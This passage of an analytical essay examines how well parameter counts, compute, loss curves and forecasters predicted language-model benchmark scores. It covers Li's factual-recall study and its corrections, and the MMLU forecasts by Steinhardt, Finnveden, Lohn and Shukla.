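Li used six reference models, ranging from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to help choose the questions. Li assigned each question to the level of the smallest reference model that could answer it. If a smaller model got a question right and a larger one got it wrong, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates.

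Some of the questions the filter removed may have been clear. A small model trained on different text can correctly answer questions that a larger one gets wrong. Such cases are evidence that something besides size affects accuracy, so removing them probably makes the fit between size and score (R² = 0.91) look closer than it is.

The gain of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters also comes partly from the benchmark's design. By design, a model like Qwen2.5 0.5B should answer about one level in seven, and a model like Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, about five in seven. That is a difference of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or 17 points per tenfold increase. Different questions could have produced a steeper slope, a flatter one or a curve, so the steady gain doesn't show that each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of factual knowledge.

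It is less clear that the filter could have hidden progress over time. The larger reference models were also mostly newer, so the filter removed questions that an older, smaller model knew and a newer, larger one didn't, which should have favoured newer models, if anything. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled without this filter, also shows almost no gain at fixed size, but only ten of the open models had published scores on it. Repeating the analysis with the dropped questions included would be a better check.

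Sturb and LawrenceC reran the study from its published code and found serious problems in the first version. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom shared a name with someone else. The code also raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models that guessed wildly, and it inflated the estimated sizes of large models. After corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that it wasn't honest to give a single figure for a closed model. The later version drops 89 questions and gives ranges for its estimates.

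The finding about time was much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the open reference models and changed the scoring. In every version, the monthly trend stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They concluded that the Densing Law fails for obscure facts but not in general, since Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall.

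Refusals could also have hidden some progress. If newer models refuse to answer more often, they lose the points that older ones gained by guessing. The effect is large in some closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the level 5 questions, while its predecessor refused 15% and scored 21.5 points higher overall. However, Li's first version penalised wrong answers, which favours models that guess less, and it also showed no improvement over time.

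Models of the same size can differ in how much knowledge they contain, even when there is no trend. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores like a typical model five times its size. Phi-3-mini scores like a model half its size, perhaps because its textbook-like training data left out a lot of trivia.

### What this means for MMLU

Li also compared how quickly scores on different tests rose among open models when size was held fixed:

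| Test | Models | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The developers reported all the scores except those on Li's own questions, and they may have tested their models in different ways. The order of the gains still makes sense. Scores rose fastest on tests that depend on reasoning, hardly changed on tests of pure recall, and rose at a rate in between on MMLU, which tests both.

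MMLU's questions come from practice exams and other study material, so most of the facts they test are probably not very obscure. If so, they resemble Li's easier levels, where a model with a few billion parameters can already do well. A small model can then reach PaLM's score by storing the common facts, reasoning better about them and being used to the question format, without storing everything that a much larger model does.

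Phi-3-mini shows that a model can do much better on one kind of test than on the other. It nearly matches PaLM on MMLU but scores only 28.9% on Li's questions, where an open model of PaLM's size would typically score about 68%. Nobody has tested PaLM on these questions, and it might have scored below 68% because Google trained it on little text for its size.

The 18-fold reduction in parameters from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini is a fair description of progress on MMLU, but it doesn't mean that a model with 3.8 billion parameters can do everything that one with 70 billion could in 2022. The smaller model may be a complete replacement for someone who needs help with school mathematics, but it would need a search engine to answer questions about minor historical figures, because it couldn't store all those facts.

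## What forecasts based on benchmark scores got right and wrong

In April 2022, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line through the MMLU scores of GPT-2 and PaLM to estimate how big a model would need to be to score 90%, roughly the estimated level of human experts. PaLM was 20.7 points short. At 14.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, closing the gap would take about 1.4 tenfold increases, or a model about 27 times PaLM's size. Other pairs of models give other answers:

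| Line through | Points per tenfold | Parameters needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and PaLM 540B | 14.5 | about 14 trillion |
| PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B | 16.6 | about 10 trillion |
| Chinchilla and PaLM 540B | 2.0 | about 9 × 10²¹ |

The last figure is 16 billion times PaLM's size, so anyone who believed that line would have concluded that no language model would ever reach 90%.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, eleven months after PaLM, with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. The first two lines imply about 8 trillion and 6 trillion parameters for that score. In December 2023, Google's *Introducing Gemini* announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, whose size is undisclosed. The model reached that score only by reasoning through each question many times.

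Open models with published sizes give a clearer comparison. In July 2024, Meta reported a five-shot score of 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller than PaLM. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, reached 90.8% in January 2025 with 671 billion parameters. The first two lines required 14 to 21 times as many.

A trend line in which scores rise with parameter count would have wrongly predicted a lower score for PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, than for PaLM. Google's report on PaLM 2, as quoted by Willison (2023), describes its largest version as significantly smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute, and significantly better at a variety of tasks.

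### Forecasts from 2020 and 2021

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that "simply scaling up" language models would solve MMLU, partly because of an experiment on professional law. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8%. When they trained it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before the same fine-tuning, it scored only 36.1%. They concluded that more text on the right subject might not be enough.

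The experiment was a poor guide because the model was so small. By 2024, the leading models scored above 60% on professional law. It is harder to say whether the broader doubt about simply scaling up was right. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on an ordinary five-shot test, without written reasoning or any way to look up facts, so scaling up was probably the main cause. But OpenAI has never published the details of GPT-4's training, so it isn't known whether everything else stayed the same, as "simply" scaling up would require.

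In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's creators, commissioned numerical forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. About 70 forecasters estimated the best score any model would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. On average, they expected 57.1% in 2022 and 63.4% in 2023.

Rae and colleagues reported 60.0% for Gopher that December, which already beat the first forecast. Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022 beat the second one fifteen months early. The same forecasters also made predictions for three other tests:

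| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MMLU and MATH both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, although a result should fall outside such a range only one time in ten. The small prizes, about $20 per person for each question, may help explain the misses. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter, and one participant, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside the range.

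Steinhardt didn't think these excuses were enough, because a different group of forecasters, with better pay and no such limit, had also been too cautious. The record MATH score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Google published the 50.3% MATH score, from its Minerva model, on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasts would have looked too optimistic if they had come due a day earlier.

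### Forecasting from the rate of progress

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) admitted to underestimating progress as well. After an hour's discussion with a research group, he made a new forecast for June 2023 that combined two estimates.

Steinhardt based his first estimate on existing models. On the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, Minerva scored 75.0% with a majority vote, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched the better of the two in every field would score about 6.7 points higher than Chinchilla overall, or 74.2%. Steinhardt expected other known improvements to add five more points, for a total of 79.2%.

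The other estimate was based on how fast the record had been rising, about 1.2 points a month. Three-quarters of that pace for a year would add 10.8 points to 74.2%, for a total of 85%.

Steinhardt gave an 18% chance that no major new language model would appear. His median forecast for the MMLU score was 82%, with a one-in-four chance of more than 89%. GPT-4's 86.4% was at about the 66th percentile of that forecast. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had made a similar forecast and did slightly better. Hypermind's median was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside its forecast range, although its forecasters had a month longer and could have read Steinhardt's post.

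Neither of Steinhardt's estimates used a parameter count. The monthly rate already included the effects of bigger models, more text and better methods, so it didn't matter which one developers pursued. But the rate can change without warning if, for example, developers run out of money or data. Steinhardt's estimate of what a larger model would gain on MATH held the training text constant, although developers usually train larger models on more text.

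Metaculus users expected 88% on MMLU by mid-2024 and 93% by mid-2025. Gemini Ultra passed 88% about six months early. MMLU's faulty questions limit scores to 93.5%, so a record of 93% would have left little room for further gains.

Expertise in forecasting didn't necessarily help. In another 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, predicted lower 2024 MMLU scores than AI experts did. A year later, Metaculus users gave about even odds that the actual score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

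Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Results on the altered images fell short of the Hypermind forecast. A 2023 review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. The errors on MMLU and MATH are therefore a poor reason to raise every forecast about AI.

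### Finnveden's forecast from loss

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried to forecast scores for models that didn't exist yet, using data from the paper by Brown and colleagues, who had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks.

Finnveden chose not to plot the scores against model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which by Kaplan's formulas was far more than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so a line through the scores would be too shallow and would underestimate what a bigger model could do with enough text.

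The method had five steps:

1. Place each model on the horizontal axis by the logarithm of its loss on text it hadn't seen.
2. Rescale each test score so that guessing is 0 and the best achievable score is 1. Where human results existed, Finnveden put the maximum about five points above them. MMLU wasn't one of the tests, but on this scale PaLM's 69.3% would be about 0.63.
3. Average the scores within each of 11 categories, such as translation and arithmetic, and then average the categories. Otherwise arithmetic, with ten tests, would have dominated the result.
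4. Fit both a straight line and an S-curve, and extend them to lower losses.
5. Use Kaplan's formulas to work out the parameters, text, compute and money needed for each loss.

Finnveden suspected that the straight lines were too optimistic above 90%, because progress would slow before reaching that level, and that the S-curves were more likely to be too low than too high. The method also assumes that two models with the same loss will score equally well on the benchmarks, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more text. This assumption is reasonable for models with similar training data, but it can fail badly otherwise, as the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher on MMLU suggests.

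Finnveden forecast that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, costing about $1 billion. He thought such scores were more likely than not after an increase of 100,000 to a million times, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better methods and cheaper hardware might cut that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

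PaLM was the first big test of the curves. Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and training text. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* reports that the model's average score fell right on the S-curve fitted to GPT-3 alone. PaLM did better than expected on SuperGLUE, about as expected on common sense and reading, and worse than expected on answering factual questions and filling in missing words.

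Finnveden was cautious about this success. Google had improved its methods in the two years since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the old trend had arguably underperformed. The average also gave equal weight to tests that differed greatly, and scores on several were already close to the maximum. Finnveden expected newer and harder tests such as MMLU to be more informative.

In May 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, this time using Hoffmann's formula for loss. PaLM 2 was close to the trend if a leaked report of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens was right. Only four tests had results for both GPT-4 and the earlier models. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions, worse on two tests of language understanding and reading, and about as expected on HellaSwag. On average it was again on trend, and perhaps slightly below it after accounting for better methods.

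These results are decent evidence that forecasts based on loss can work for a model with many times the compute. Such forecasts are much better than those based on parameter counts. But the results don't test the prediction about near-perfect scores, and we can't learn much about GPT-4 from four nearly solved tests.

The switch to Hoffmann's formula also shows how parameter counts can mislead a forecaster. On Finnveden's method, the new formula brought good test scores closer, because developers could get a lower loss from the same compute. But some forecasts of human-level AI based the number of parameters it would need on the number of connections in the human brain. Hoffmann's formula pushed those forecasts back, because it called for more training text per parameter. When Finnveden updated one such model, its median estimate of the compute required rose about 300-fold.

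### Lohn's estimate of the cost of each gain

Lohn made the best case for pessimism, based on the cost of improvement. On OpenAI's curve for programming problems, each tenfold increase in training cost removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

A bigger model also costs more to run. Hoffmann recommends increasing parameters with the square root of training compute, so spending 100 times more on training makes each answer about 10 times more expensive. Lohn's formula puts the running cost per thousand tokens at roughly $0.24 for a model that costs $100 million to train and about $24 for one that costs a trillion dollars. Users would pay 100 times more for the larger model, and its success rate would be 17 points higher.

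This argument doesn't depend on a ratio between unlike quantities, and it holds even if capability is worth a lot. But it assumes that the method of training and using the model stays the same. Lohn estimated that matching the record of the time through scaling alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars, but researchers had set that record with GPT-4.

The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's curve covers only 23 fairly easy problems, while the record probably covers the full set. But GPT-4 on its own scored lower on the full set (67%) than on the 23 problems, so the comparison probably understates how much the better methods achieved.

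Lohn also argued that diminishing returns were already slowing the growth of the largest models. About 250 days passed between the first and second GPT models, 500 between the second and third, and 1,000 between the third and fourth. If the gap had doubled again, GPT-5 would have arrived in late 2028. OpenAI released it in August 2025, less than 900 days after GPT-4. A company can call any model GPT-5, so the release date is weak evidence about how fast compute grew, and the earlier gaps were equally weak evidence of a slowdown.

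Lohn was more clearly right about the demand for small models. In July 2023, the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, had 25 times as many downloads as the largest, with 65 billion. Lohn suggested that the small model was good enough for many purposes and could run on a single chip. The leading developers soon moved toward smaller models too.

Lohn never claimed that AI progress would stop. The report says that researchers' ingenuity can outperform investment in scale, and that small gains might be especially valuable. It has held up well as a forecast of the gains from scale alone, but if it had been a forecast of the best scores, it would have been wrong on the day it appeared.

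### Shukla's scaling wall

If Shukla were right that another tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro, companies planning much larger training runs would be wasting most of their money.

The curve goes through two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Shukla gives no source for either figure, and the first seems to be wrong. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Claude 4.1. If Shukla's estimate for it is right, Claude 4.1 used about 1.6 times as much compute as Llama 3 70B, instead of ten times as much. Either most of the difference between their scores would then come from something other than compute, or the return to compute would be several times larger than the curve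 implies.

A curve fitted to only two models also leaves no data to test it with. Lohn fitted a curve with three constants to four LLaMA models, and put the results in an appendix because they were likely to contain a lot of error.

Shukla uses 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula as the exponent for compute, but it is the exponent for parameters. When parameters and text grow together in the best proportion, the exponent for compute is α × β ÷ (α + β), or about 0.15 with the published constants. Using 0.34 makes the avoidable part of the loss fall by 54% with each tenfold increase in compute instead of 30%, so the curve levels off much too soon. Shukla allows for a 25% error in the exponent, but that lowers it only to about 0.26.

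The essay's figures are also inconsistent. It gives a rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at Claude 4.1's level, where the curve reaches 90%, and the rate falls by a factor of about 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. The first tenfold increase would therefore add about seven points and the second about two, so the claim of one or two points fits only the second. All gains beyond Claude 4.1's level would total more than nine points and bring the score to about 99%, but the essay describes the curve as levelling off near 95%.

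Shukla also charts MMLU-Pro scores for GPT-3 and Chinchilla without giving a source. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, and DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so outsiders couldn't have tested it on the new benchmark. The chart places Chinchilla above Llama 2 70B, although Llama 2 scores slightly higher on the original MMLU. The older models' points are most likely their scores on the original test, which is easier and has four options per question instead of up to ten. These points didn't determine the curve, but Shukla attributes the early models' position above it to better design or data, when the easier test may be the reason.

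The essay uses a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro as a proxy for human-level AI. But Claude 4.1 had already reached that score on the essay's own curve, and Shukla clearly doesn't think Claude 4.1 was human-level AI. If a model can do almost all of a test without having an ability, the test can't show how far away that ability is.

Shukla is right that scores near a ceiling must rise slowly, and a company choosing between models at 90% and 92% may reasonably prefer the cheaper one. But this slowdown comes from MMLU-Pro's ceiling and would happen regardless of returns to scale.

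### Inputs for a better forecast

GPT-4's score makes it possible to see how much each input matters. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters multiplied PaLM's chance-corrected odds on MMLU by 2.3. Google trained both models on about the same amount of text, so compute rose by the same factor as parameters. Extending that trend gives three different forecasts for GPT-4, depending on what goes in:

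| Input | GPT-4 relative to PaLM | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 3.3 | 77% |
| Training compute | × 8 | 82% |
| Training compute and better methods | × 20 | 87% |
| Actual score | | 86.4% |

The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. The third row also assumes that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, which multiplies GPT-4's effective compute by about 2.6 over the eleven months between the two models.

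The third forecast is so close partly by luck. The trend rests on two models, OpenAI has confirmed neither GPT-4's parameter count nor its compute, and the rate of improvement in methods is uncertain. A forecaster in 2022 would also have had to guess how much OpenAI was about to spend. But the order of the rows makes sense, because the parameter count doesn't reflect the extra text GPT-4 learned from, and compute alone doesn't reflect improvements in how developers used that compute.

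Compute is a good guide only if developers can find enough text to train on. Finnveden estimated in 2020 that the largest public collection of web text held a little over a trillion tokens, and thought that books, private messages or video could extend the supply at least tenfold. Qwen3 4B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than developers could count on from the 2020 estimate, though other models generated some of that text.

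A forecast also stops being informative about ability once the test has no room left for improvement. For a model with 100 times more effective compute than GPT-4, the trend in the table gives about 97% on MMLU, which is above the ceiling set by the faulty questions.

### Progress after MMLU levelled off

Gemini Ultra scored 90% on MMLU at the end of 2023, only about four points above GPT-4, and few points were left to gain after that. Someone who followed AI only through MMLU would have seen progress nearly stop.

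Other measures show the opposite. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, describes how quickly they went out of date. One, made in mid-January 2026, concerned the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. By early March it already looked too low. The forecaster also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, and the forecaster at first counted this prediction as wrong too, then decided the case was more ambiguous.

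In 2021, even the largest Gopher model still scored at chance on MMLU's high school mathematics questions, and nobody could have predicted from that flat trend that models would prove new theorems five years later. That advance took different training and time to reason as well as more compute, so it doesn't measure the gains from making models larger.

Models have also improved at forecasting. ForecastBench tests how well people and AI systems predict future events, so a model can't have memorised the answers during training. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were likely about as accurate as superforecasters, whose forecasts for MMLU four years earlier had been too low.
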